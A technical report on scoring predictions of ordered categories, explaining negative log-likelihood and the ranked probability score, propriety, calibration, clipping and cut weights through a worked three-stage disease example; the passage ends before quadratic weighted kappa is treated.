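# Scoring predictions of ordered categories: negative log-likelihood, the ranked probability score and quadratic weighted kappa

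## Ordered outcomes, forecasts and the example used throughout

Ordinal prediction means assigning cases to classes that have a natural order, such as cancer stages, essay grades or ratings from one to five stars. Three common measures score how well a model or a person does this. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the class that occurred. The ranked probability score (RPS) is the squared error of the cumulative probabilities, where the cumulative probability of a class is the chance of that class or any lower one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the agreement between two sets of grades, corrected for chance, with penalties that grow as the square of the distance between the grades. The three measures can rank the same models differently, so a model may have the best QWK in a group and the worst NLL.

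### Order without distances

Cancer stages I, II and III are ordered from less to more advanced, but the labels don't imply that the step from I to II is as large as the step from II to III. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) make the same point about a peer-review scale that runs from strong accept through undecided to strong reject, where the steps between neighbouring verdicts need not match any fixed numerical interval. They rely on S. S. Stevens's 1946 theory of measurement, in which the order of values on an ordinal scale has meaning but the size of the gaps between them does not. Renumbering the classes 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 10 therefore loses no information.

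Calling a positive film review negative is plainly a worse error than calling it neutral, but saying how much worse requires an assumption about the distances between classes, which an ordered scale doesn't define. Amigó and colleagues illustrate the problem with two batches of peer reviews. In the first, 193 of 402 verdicts are "undecided" and reviewers rarely go beyond the weak verdicts, so weak accept and weak reject are nearly opposite opinions. In the second, most reviewers take a clear stance, so the same two verdicts are close together. To fix this, they make the distance between two classes depend on how many cases fall between them. The three common measures are cruder, because NLL uses no distances, and RPS and QWK in their usual forms treat the classes as evenly spaced.

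### Forecasts, hard grades and rankings

Let K be the number of classes, numbered 1 to K from lowest to highest. A *forecast* is a probability for each class, written p = (p_1, ..., p_K), with the probabilities summing to 1. A *hard grade* is a single predicted class. A *decision rule* turns a forecast into a hard grade. Suppose the forecast is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Choosing the most probable class gives grade 1. Rounding the mean, 1 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.80, gives grade 2. Grade 1 is more likely to be exactly right, but grade 2 has the smaller expected squared error (0.70 against 1.30). Any measure computed on hard grades therefore depends partly on the decision rule.

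A forecast that gives only a class also cannot be converted back into probabilities. In *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes*, Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020) compared several models on ratings of wine quality. One model gave only a class for each wine, so they had to leave its NLL and RPS blank. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) recalls a definition used in meteorology in the 1960s and 1970s, under which any categorical forecast is hedged, meaning that it departs from what the forecaster believes, unless the forecaster is certain.

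Predictions also rank the cases from those likely to turn out low to those likely to turn out high. This *ranking* can be perfect even when every grade is wrong. Amigó and colleagues give the example of a system that labels three items very high, high and low when the true labels are high, low and very low. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, remark that researchers have developed the evaluation of decisions, probabilities and rankings largely in isolation from one another. For ordered classes, the most important distinction is between measures of hard grades, such as QWK, and measures of forecasts, such as NLL and RPS. *ClinReadNet* (2026), a paper on grading the quality of CT scans, divides ordinal measures the same way.

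### Scoring rules and propriety

A *scoring rule* is a function S(p, y) that gives one number to a forecast p and the class y that occurred. Let lower numbers be better, as with a penalty. If the true probabilities are q, the expected score of the forecast p is the average over the possible outcomes:

S(p, q) = q_1 S(p, 1) + ... + q_K S(p, K).

The rule is *proper* if the true probabilities q get the best expected score, so that S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p. It is *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. The difference S(p, q) − S(q, q) is the *excess score* of p, which is never negative under a proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

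Two outcomes are enough to show what goes wrong without this property. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster reports a probability p. A natural-looking penalty is the absolute error, which is 1 − p if it rains and p if it stays dry. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so the forecaster does best by reporting 1. The expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a false claim of certainty. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the general result that, under absolute error, the best report is always 0 or 1, depending only on whether the true probability is below or above one half.

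Squaring the error fixes this. The expected penalty becomes 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². This is lowest only when p is the true probability, 0.7, so the squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper. The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 1 when the outcome with the higher forecast probability fails to occur, and 0 otherwise. It is proper because no report has a lower expected penalty than the truth, but it isn't strictly proper because every report above one half does equally well.

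| Reported chance of rain (true chance 0.7) | Absolute error | Squared error | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.496 | 0.246 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The zero-one score averaged over cases is the misclassification rate. A forecaster gets the same score whether they give a category a probability of 0.51 or 1.00.

Improper rules have also been used in practice to score forecasts of ordered categories. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight influenza forecasting competitions, teams gave probabilities for outcomes such as the week when the season would peak. The organisers thought a forecast one week out was good enough for public health purposes, so the score was the logarithm of the total probability assigned to weeks within one week of the true peak, with higher scores being better. *An extended note on the multibin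 logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. An honest forecast scores log 1 = 0 if the peak comes in week 4 and log(2/3) = −0.405 if it comes in week 3 or 5, for an expected score of −0.270. If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of week 4, the score is 0, the best possible, in all three cases.

Bracher applied the trick to forecasts a Los Alamos team had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Distorting them improved the average score on all seven targets, and for flu activity one week ahead it raised the score from −0.30 to −0.19. The distorted forecasts had gaps and spikes that would have made them of little use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose, but a team that tunes its model to the official score by cross-validation may distort its forecasts in the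 same way without noticing.

*Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) gives a reason to use proper scores that doesn't depend on the forecaster's honesty, so it also applies to models, which have no motives. If a score is improper, there is some forecast q that scores worse on average than another forecast even when the outcomes are drawn from q. Such a score can rank the less accurate of two forecasts higher.

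A proper scoring rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how other forecasts rank. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Since real models are all imperfect, the choice between two proper rules can change which model ranks higher.

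### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives many patients a 0.8 chance of stage 3, about 80% of them will have it. Measuring calibration requires outcomes as well as forecasts. A forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases. A *base-rate forecast*, for example, gives every case the overall class frequencies and is calibrated by construction. Gneiting and Raftery make the same observation about its counterpart in weather forecasting, the climatological forecast.

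*Discrimination* is how well predictions separate cases with higher outcomes from cases with lower ones. With two classes, the usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, so it depends only on how the predictions rank the cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and scores 0.91 on this measure. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change this score, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

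### Five forecasters

With real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a measure has picked the best forecast. An invented population avoids this problem because its true probabilities are known. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) drew 10,000 observations from known distributions and compared four made-up forecasters, one of whom always forecast the true distribution. The standard calibration plot of the time looked essentially the same for all four, a weakness that would have been hard to demonstrate with real weather data.

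This report uses a smaller example, a disease with three stages and a screening test that divides patients into two equally common groups. The true probabilities of stages 1, 2 and 3 are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in group A and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) in group B. Among 200 patients, 100 from each group, the expected counts are 60 in stage 1, 80 in stage 2 and 60 in stage 3, so the overall frequencies are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The test is informative but not decisive, since a patient in group A is five times as likely to be in stage 1 as in stage 3 but still has a 10% chance of being in stage 3.

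Five forecasters know which group each patient belongs to. Four of them make some use of it.

| Forecaster | Forecast for group A | Forecast for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) |
| Overconfident | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) |
| Swapped | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Near-zero | (0.55, 0.4499, 0.0001) | (0.0001, 0.4499, 0.55) |
| Base-rate | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) |

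The truthful forecaster should come first on any sensible measure, but the other four are worth ranking by eye before applying any formula. The overconfident forecaster favours the right stage in both groups but far too strongly, giving a probability of 0.90 to a stage that occurs half the time. The swapped forecaster gives the likeliest stage its correct probability but swaps the probabilities of the other two, so for a group A patient it makes stage 3 four times as likely as stage 2, when the reverse is true. The near-zero forecaster is within 0.05 of the true probability for each of the two common stages but gives the remaining one a probability of 1 in 10,000, although it occurs in one patient in ten. The base-rate forecaster gives every patient the same probabilities, which are correct for the population as a whole.

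Someone who judges by the size of the errors would probably rank the near-zero forecaster second. A doctor who had cancelled a follow-up because of that 0.0001 might rank that forecaster last. It's not obvious whether a forecaster who ignores the test is better or worse than one who uses it and gets the details wrong.

Logarithms are natural throughout. RPS is averaged over the K − 1 cuts between neighbouring classes, of which there are two in this example. Kook and colleagues also use this average, but *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the plain sum over four ordered confidence labels, which makes its values three times as large. Lower is better for NLL and RPS, and higher is better for QWK. Gneiting and Raftery write their scores as rewards, with higher better, but most later work reverses the sign. The true probabilities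 are known here, so the expected scores have no sampling error.

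## Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of n forecasts is the average of their individual scores:

NLL = −(1/n) × [ln p(y_1) + ... + ln p(y_n)],

where p(y_i) is the probability that the forecast for case i gave to its outcome y_i. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.303. Each halving of the probability adds the same 0.693. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the rule in 1952. Weather forecasters know it as the ignorance score, and machine learning researchers train classifiers on it under the name of cross-entropy.

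In the three-stage example, the truthful forecaster's expected NLL for a patient in group A is

0.5 × 0.6931 + 0.4 × 0.9163 + 0.1 × 2.3026 = 0.943.

The near-zero forecaster, whose forecast is (0.55, 0.4499, 0.0001), has an expected NLL of

0.5 × 0.5978 + 0.4 × 0.7987 + 0.1 × 9.2103 = 1.539.

Group B is the mirror image and gives the same two numbers. The near-zero forecaster scores better than the truthful one on nine patients in ten, by about 0.1 each. It scores worse overall because it gets 9.2 on the tenth patient, compared with 2.3 for the truthful forecaster.

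### Why the true probabilities score best

When the true probabilities are q, the excess score of a forecast p under NLL is

S(p, q) − S(q, q) = q_1 ln(q_1/p_1) + ... + q_K ln(q_K/p_K).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. To prove that NLL is strictly proper, we need only show that the divergence is positive unless p equals q.

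The line x − 1 touches the curve ln x at x = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so ln x ≤ x − 1. Setting x = p_k/q_k and multiplying by q_k gives q_k ln(p_k/q_k) ≤ p_k − q_k for each class. If q_k is 0, the left side is 0 and the inequality still holds. Summing over the classes makes the right side 1 − 1 = 0 and the left side minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least 0. It equals 0 only if p_k = q_k for every class.

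For the near-zero forecaster, the three terms are −0.048, −0.047 and 0.691, which add up to 0.596, the difference between 1.539 and 0.943. The score of the true distribution, S(q, q), is the Shannon entropy of q, which is 0.943 here. No forecaster who knows only the test result can have a lower expected score.

The divergence isn't symmetric, and this affects how NLL ranks imperfect forecasts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two forecasts of a yes-or-no event that err by the same amount in opposite directions. It proves that the more cautious one has the better expected log score if the error is smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 has an excess score of 0.154 and a forecast of 0.5 has an excess of 0.082. Under squared error, both have an excess of 0.04.

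The same error also increases the expected negative log-likelihood more when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the approximate increase from a small error in a yes-or-no forecast as half the squared error times 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. This multiplier is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.01. For the Brier score it is always 2.

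### Reading a difference between two scores

The average of the logarithms of several numbers is the logarithm of the numbers' geometric mean, so exp(−NLL) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0.389 for the truthful forecaster and 0.215 for the near-zero one. The truthful forecaster therefore typically gave the outcome about 1.8 times as much probability, and the logarithm of this ratio is the gap of 0.596 between their scores.

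Dividing the gap by ln 2 converts it to bits, which gives 0.86 here. Du (2020) explains in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a gap of one bit means one forecaster gave the observed outcomes twice the probability that the other did, on geometric average. He argues that squared error and similar scores have no equally direct interpretation, because they depend partly on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen.

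Du also recalls a betting interpretation. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from the near-zero forecast, so that a winning bet on stage k pays back 1/p_k for each unit staked, where p_k is that forecast's probability for the stage. For each patient, a gambler spreads all their money over the three stages in proportion to the truthful forecast. The gambler's money is then multiplied by the truthful forecast's probability for the stage that occurred, divided by the near-zero forecast's probability for it. In the long run, the money grows by a factor of about 1.8 per patient.

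The difference between two models' negative log-likelihoods, summed over cases, is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which Bayesian statisticians use to update their relative belief in the two models. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the logarithmic rule is the only scoring rule consistent with this use.

A small test set can still give the wrong ranking. With ten patients, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none is in the stage to which the near-zero forecaster gives almost no probability, and then that forecaster scores better than the truthful one. With 50 patients, the chance falls to 0.5%. An NLL is hard to interpret on its own because the lowest achievable score depends on how predictable the cases are. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery advise considerable care when comparing scores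 from different sets of cases.

### Locality

NLL is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) shows that if a reward for reporting a probability distribution p is smooth, local and strictly proper, it must have the form A ln p(y) + B(y), where y is the outcome, A is a positive constant and B depends only on y. B is the same for every forecaster, so it can't affect a ranking on the same cases. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a similar result in 1966, and *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that their theorem doesn't need the assumption that the score is differentiable.

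Suppose there are three or more classes and the penalty is s_k(p_k) when class k occurs. The expected penalty is q_1 s_1(p_1) + ... + q_K s_K(p_K), and propriety requires it to be lowest at p = q. Moving a little probability from one class to another at that point must therefore leave the expected penalty unchanged to first order, so q_k × s_k′(q_k) must be the same for every class, where s_k′ is the slope of s_k. If q_1 stays fixed while probability moves between classes 2 and 3, the value for class 1 doesn't change, so the value for class 2 can't either, even though q_2 has changed. The product x × s_k′(x) is therefore constant, which means s_k(x) is a multiple of log x plus a constant.

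With two classes the argument fails, because q_2 cannot change while q_1 stays fixed. Other local rules are then possible, such as the squared error for the chance of rain. With three classes, the same formula, (1 − p(y))², can give a dishonest forecast a lower expected penalty than the honest one. For a patient in group A, the honest forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an expected penalty of 0.350, but the forecast (0.556, 0.444, 0), which gives stage 3 no chance, has one of 0.322. The Brier score for several classes avoids this by also adding the squares of the probabilities given to the other classes, so it isn't local.

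Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, call the log score "essentially the only" strictly local proper rule. Weaker definitions of locality allow others. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) characterises rules that may also use the probabilities of points in a chosen neighbourhood of the outcome. For grades, this neighbourhood could be the grades just above and below.

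Because NLL is local, rearranging the probability among the classes that didn't occur doesn't change a case's score. For a patient in group A who turns out to be in stage 1, the truthful forecaster gave 0.4 to stage 2 and 0.1 to stage 3, the swapped forecaster gave 0.1 and 0.4, and both score 0.693. The swapped forecaster still has a worse average, 1.359 against 0.943, but only because some other patients in the group are in stage 2, where it gave a probability of 0.1. Its average would be the same if the two stages it confused were at opposite ends of the scale. In the choice between NLL and the ranked probability score, the main dispute is whether a score for ordered classes should be sensitive to the distance between classes.

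One argument for locality is fairness. Bickel points out that under other rules a student can give the correct answer more probability than a classmate and still get a lower mark. Suppose an exam question has three options and the first is correct. One student answers (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). Under the quadratic rule (higher is better), the first student gets 0.50 and the second 0.55, because the second spread the remaining probability more evenly. Under NLL (lower is better), the first student does better, with 0.693 against 0.799.

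In practice such reversals may matter little. Stanford University's introductory graduate course in decision analysis used logarithmic scoring for a midterm with 15 four-option multiple-choice questions. Bickel rescored five years of these exams, taken by 1,030 students, and found a rank correlation of 0.991 between total marks under the logarithmic and quadratic rules. The agreement was weaker in an earlier experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast stock prices in five categories. The correlation was between 0.768 and 0.938 in single sessions and 0.864 for the average over ten sessions. A blog post on Bernardo's theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, describes locality as reasonable but harder to motivate than propriety.

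### Models that use the order

NLL ignores the order of the classes, but a model trained on it doesn't have to. The usual way to build the order in is a *cumulative-link model*. It assumes that each case has a hidden continuous quantity, such as the severity of a disease, and that cut points divide this quantity into classes. In the most common version, the *proportional odds model*, the cumulative probability of class k for a case with predictor x is

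P_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_k − βx))),

where θ_1 < θ_2 < ... are the cut points and β is the effect of the predictor. The probability of class k is the difference P_k − P_(k−1). Raising x by one multiplies the odds of being above class k by exp(β), and this factor is the same for every k.

The three-stage example fits this model exactly. Let x be 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The odds of being above stage 1 are 1 in group A and 9 in group B, and the odds of being above stage 2 are 1/9 and 1. Both odds are 9 times higher in group B, so β = ln 9 = 2.197, and the cut points are 0 and 2.197. These three parameters reproduce the truthful forecast for both groups, whereas a model that ignored the order would need four. Listing the stages in the order 1, 3, 2 would not change the NLL of any forecast, but no single β would then fit both cuts.

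Kook and colleagues state explicitly that the loss is still the same negative log-likelihood and that only the parameters take account of the order. They combine such models with neural networks that can process images. Their most flexible version can by construction match an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, and it trains faster when the classes are ordered. The cumulative form also handles vague labels. If a rater can only say that a wine deserves a 5 or a 6, the likelihood is the total probability of those two grades. NLL scores both kinds of model in the same way, with no bonus for using the order, so an order-aware model can have a worse NLL than a plain classifier if the proportional odds assumption is badly wrong.

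### Zeros and near-zeros

NLL has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives probability 0 to a class that then occurs, the score for that case is infinite, and so is the average over any set of cases that includes it. The rule is still proper, since Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a regular scoring rule allows an infinite penalty where the forecast probability is 0. But average NLL can't rank two models that each make one such error, however different their other forecasts are. Treating hard grades as forecasts with probability 1 on one class makes the average NLL infinite if any grade is wrong. Forecast probabilities of 0 can also arise when researchers estimate probabilities by sampling a language model's answers a limited number of times.

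Very small probabilities have a milder version of the same effect. In the example, the near-zero forecaster gives a probability of 0.0001 to the stage that contains 20 of the 200 patients. These 20 account for 60% of its total NLL, compared with 24% for the truthful forecaster.

Supporters of the log score think it should work this way. A probability of 0 is a claim that the event cannot happen, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it. If the event happens, the claim was false, however good the other forecasts were. The consequences can also be serious, as for the patient whose doctor cancelled a follow-up because of the 0.0001. Du recommends including the log score in every evaluation of probability forecasts. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that it should be the standard criterion for both training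 and evaluation, partly because non-local scores can favour forecasts that gave the outcome little or no probability.

The main objection to NLL is that it is fragile. Dawid and colleagues note that likelihood methods can perform quite poorly when a model is only slightly wrong, and they study alternative scores that limit the influence of any one observation. Wrong labels are the clearest case. Suppose that a model gives stage 1 a probability of 0.9999 for patients who are all truly in stage 1, but a clerk has entered the wrong stage for one patient in a hundred. Its NLL for the event "stage 1" is 0.092. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 has a lower NLL, 0.056, although its prediction is further from the patients' true stage.

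Every proper score has this problem to some degree, because it evaluates predictions against the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, but the size of the effect differs. Under squared error, the more accurate model scores worse by only 0.0001, on a score of about 0.01. A test set with hand-assigned grades will usually contain some mistakes, so a large NLL may be due to a few wrong labels as much as to a bad model. Looking at the cases with the highest NLL is an easy way to find out which.

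Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Metaculus scores its forecasters with the logarithmic rule, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

### Clipping

The usual remedy for zeros is *clipping*, which raises any probability below a small floor to that floor before taking the logarithm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on the confidence that AI agents report, uses a floor of 0.000001, so the worst possible score for one case is 13.8. The choice of floor is arbitrary, and it can change how forecasters rank. For example, a sixth forecaster gives group A the forecast (0.55, 0.45, 0) and group B the reverse, (0, 0.45, 0.55). The base-rate forecaster has an expected NLL of 1.089 and the truthful one 0.943, and none of the floors below affects either score.

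| Floor | Expected NLL of the forecaster with a zero | Compared with base-rate (1.089) and truthful (0.943) |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | worse than both |
| 0.000001 | 2.000 | worse than both |
| 0.001 | 1.309 | worse than both |
| 0.01 | 1.079 | better than base-rate |
| 0.05 | 0.918 | better than both |

In the last row a false forecast scores better than the true probabilities, so the clipped score is improper. This happens because the forecaster gets credit for a probability of 0.05 on the rare stage without taking it from the other two. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train a language model to forecast events in *AlphaBet*, acknowledge that the log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper.

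Let q be the true probability of a rare class and ε the floor. Reporting 0 for this class frees probability for the others, which lowers the expected score by about q, and changes the class's own contribution from q ln(1/q) to q ln(1/ε). The false report therefore gives a better expected score when 1 + ln(1/q) > ln(1/ε), or roughly when q < 2.7ε. A floor of 0.000001 has almost no effect on propriety, but a single case can still score 13.8. Raising the floor to 0.05 lowers the worst possible score to 3.0 but gives forecasters a reason to report 0 for any class with a true probability below about 13%.

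*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a much higher floor. It cuts off the log-likelihood of each token (a word or part of a word) at −2, so any probability below 0.135 gets the same score. The paper calls this "one specific choice among many" and repeats the comparison with a lower floor and with two smooth transformations. The main models stayed in the same order, but as the floor dropped further, a few tokens with very low probabilities began to distort the results for the weakest settings.

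*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, grouped the possible death counts into bins and made sure that every bin had some probability. The organisers conceded that binning made the score improper, and they used the score only as a secondary measure.

Forecasters can also remove zeros from their forecasts before the outcomes are known. If the near-zero forecaster mixes its forecast with 1% of the base rates, its probability for the rare stage rises from 0.0001 to 0.0031 and its expected NLL falls from 1.539 to 1.199. Because this changes the forecast and not the scoring rule, NLL remains strictly proper for the submitted forecasts. The modeller can choose the mixture weight on separate data, like any other model parameter.

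## The ranked probability score

Unlike negative log-likelihood, the ranked probability score (RPS) depends on how a forecast distributes probability among the categories that didn't occur. The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how it grew from a note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology* into a major tool of forecast evaluation.

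A scale with K classes has K − 1 cuts between neighbouring classes. Each cut corresponds to a yes-or-no question, "is the outcome class k or lower?", and the forecast probability of a yes is the cumulative probability P_k. RPS is the average squared error of these probabilities:

RPS(p, y) = [(P_1 − O_1)² + ... + (P_(K−1) − O_(K−1))²] / (K − 1),

where O_k is 1 if the outcome y is class k or lower and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is 0. The worst is 1, for a forecaster who was certain of one end of the scale when the outcome was at the other. With two classes there is only one cut, and RPS is the ordinary squared error for a yes-or-no event.

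In the three-stage example, the two questions are whether the patient is in stage 1 and whether the patient is in stage 1 or 2. For a patient in group A, the truthful forecaster gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Outcome | Chance | Squared error, "stage 1?" | Squared error, "stage 1 or 2?" | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Stage 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
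| Stage 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The expected score is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.170, and group B gives the same number.

The RPS can also score hard grades if we treat each grade as a forecast with probability 1 on one class. Every cut between the grade and the outcome then has an error of 1, and every other cut has an error of 0, so the score is the distance in classes between the grade and the outcome, divided by K − 1. Averaged over cases, this is the mean absolute error of the grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

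### Strict propriety

Let Q_k be the true probability that the outcome is class k or lower. The expected squared error at cut k is

Q_k(1 − P_k)² + (1 − Q_k)P_k² = Q_k(1 − Q_k) + (P_k − Q_k)².

This is the earlier rain calculation with Q_k in place of 0.7. The term Q_k(1 − Q_k) doesn't depend on the forecast, so the excess score is the average of the other term over the cuts:

S(p, q) − S(q, q) = [(P_1 − Q_1)² + ... + (P_(K−1) − Q_(K−1))²] / (K − 1).

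The excess is 0 only if P_k = Q_k at every cut. The forecast then equals the true distribution, because each class probability is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities. RPS is therefore strictly proper.

Kook and colleagues state the opposite in an appendix. They show that RPS is proper, also by adding up squared errors, but say it isn't strictly proper because individual probabilities can be swapped without changing the sum. This can happen for a single outcome. If a patient turns out to be in stage 2, the forecasts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) both score 0.13. But strict propriety depends on the expected score, and for a patient in group A those forecasts have expected scores of 0.170 and 0.330. Swapping unequal probabilities always changes at least one cumulative probability.

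Other authors treat the score as strictly proper, including Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, use it in a scheme that rewards peer reviewers for honest reports, and the scheme's guarantee of honesty depends on strict propriety. Strict propriety also matters when training a model on RPS, because a score that was only proper might be lowest for several forecasts, most of them false.

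### Sensitivity to distance

The statistician Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein formally defined this property in 1970, and Carvalho and colleagues restate his definition. For an outcome j, a forecast p′ is *more distant* from j than a different forecast p if P′_k ≥ P_k at every cut below class j and P′_k ≤ P_k at every cut from j upwards. This means we can turn p′ into p by moving probability only towards j. A scoring rule is *sensitive to distance* if the less distant forecast always gets the better score.

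RPS has this property. At a cut below the outcome, the right answer is no, so the error is P_k. At every other cut, the right answer is yes, so the error is 1 − P_k. Moving probability towards the outcome makes at least one error smaller and none larger. In 1970 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, rewrote Epstein's score as the sum of the squares of these errors.

*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) recommends RPS for grading medical images and compares the forecasts (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/4, 0, 3/4) when the outcome is class 1. Both give class 1 a probability of 1/4, so both have an NLL of 1.386. Their cumulative probabilities for the first two classes are (1/4, 1) and (1/4, 1/4), while a perfect forecast would have (1, 1). RPS is therefore (9/16 + 0)/2 = 0.281 for the forecast that puts its remaining probability on class 2, and (9/16 + 9/16)/2 = 0.5625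 for the one that puts it on class 3. The paper prints these scores as 1/8 and 1/4, which are too low, but the ratio of two is right.

RPS also separates the swapped forecaster from the truthful one. When a patient in group A turns out to be in stage 1, NLL gives both forecasters the same score, but RPS is 0.205 for the swapped forecaster and 0.13 for the truthful one, because the swapped forecaster put 0.4 on stage 3 and the truthful one put 0.4 on stage 2.

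Hilfiker and colleagues use a second formula for RPS which is helpful for understanding the disputes about it. Draw two classes J and J′ independently at random from the forecast. Then

(K − 1) × RPS = (average distance between J and y) − ½ × (average distance between J and J′),

where the distance between two classes is the difference between their numbers. For the truthful forecast in group A and an outcome of stage 1, the average distance to the outcome is 0.6 and the average distance between two draws is 0.68, so the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.34 = 0.26, and the RPS is 0.13 as before. The subtracted term is a credit for spread. Without it, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the median class, however uncertain the outcome.

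The same formula can use other distances between classes. Hilfiker and colleagues treat the classes as points in a network and measure distance along its links. This gives RPS when the points form a single chain, and the multiclass Brier score when every point is linked to every other, so that all classes are equally far apart. A network could also represent a scale on which one grade splits into two subtypes with no order between them.

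Because RPS depends on the whole forecast, a forecast that gave the outcome no probability can beat one that gave it some. Suppose the outcome is the middle of three classes. The forecast (0.5, 0, 0.5) scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.2825 for (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). Du calls this kind of evaluation "unfortunate" and shows that all the non-local rules he considers can produce it. The example doesn't contradict sensitivity to distance, because neither forecast is more distant than the other by Staël von Holstein's definition. The second is further from the outcome at the lower cut and nearer at the upper one.

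### Weights on the cuts

RPS treats the classes as evenly spaced because it gives every cut the same weight. The connection between weight and spacing comes from the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel define for a real-valued outcome as the integral, over all values x, of the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability at x and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If the classes sit at positions on a line, both functions are constant between neighbouring positions, so each gap contributes its squared difference multiplied by its length. The cuts therefore have equal weights when the classes are at 1, 2 and 3, but the second cut has eight times the weight of the first when they are at 1, 2 and 10.

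A weighted RPS is the weighted average of the squared errors at the cuts, with a fixed weight w_k for each cut. The excess score becomes the weighted average of (P_k − Q_k)², so the rule stays strictly proper if every weight is positive. It also stays sensitive to distance, by the same argument as before. A weight of 0 removes a cut, which merges the two classes on either side of it and leaves the score proper but not strictly proper.

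The weights can change a ranking. In group A, the swapped forecaster has cumulative probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 against true values of 0.5 and 0.9, an excess of 0.045. The base-rate forecaster has 0.3 and 0.7, an excess of 0.040. If the cut between stages 1 and 2 counts double, because treatment begins at stage 2 for example, the swapped forecaster's excess falls to 0.030 while the base-rate forecaster's stays at 0.040. (Over both groups together this can't happen, since group B is the mirror image of group A and the weights cancel out.)

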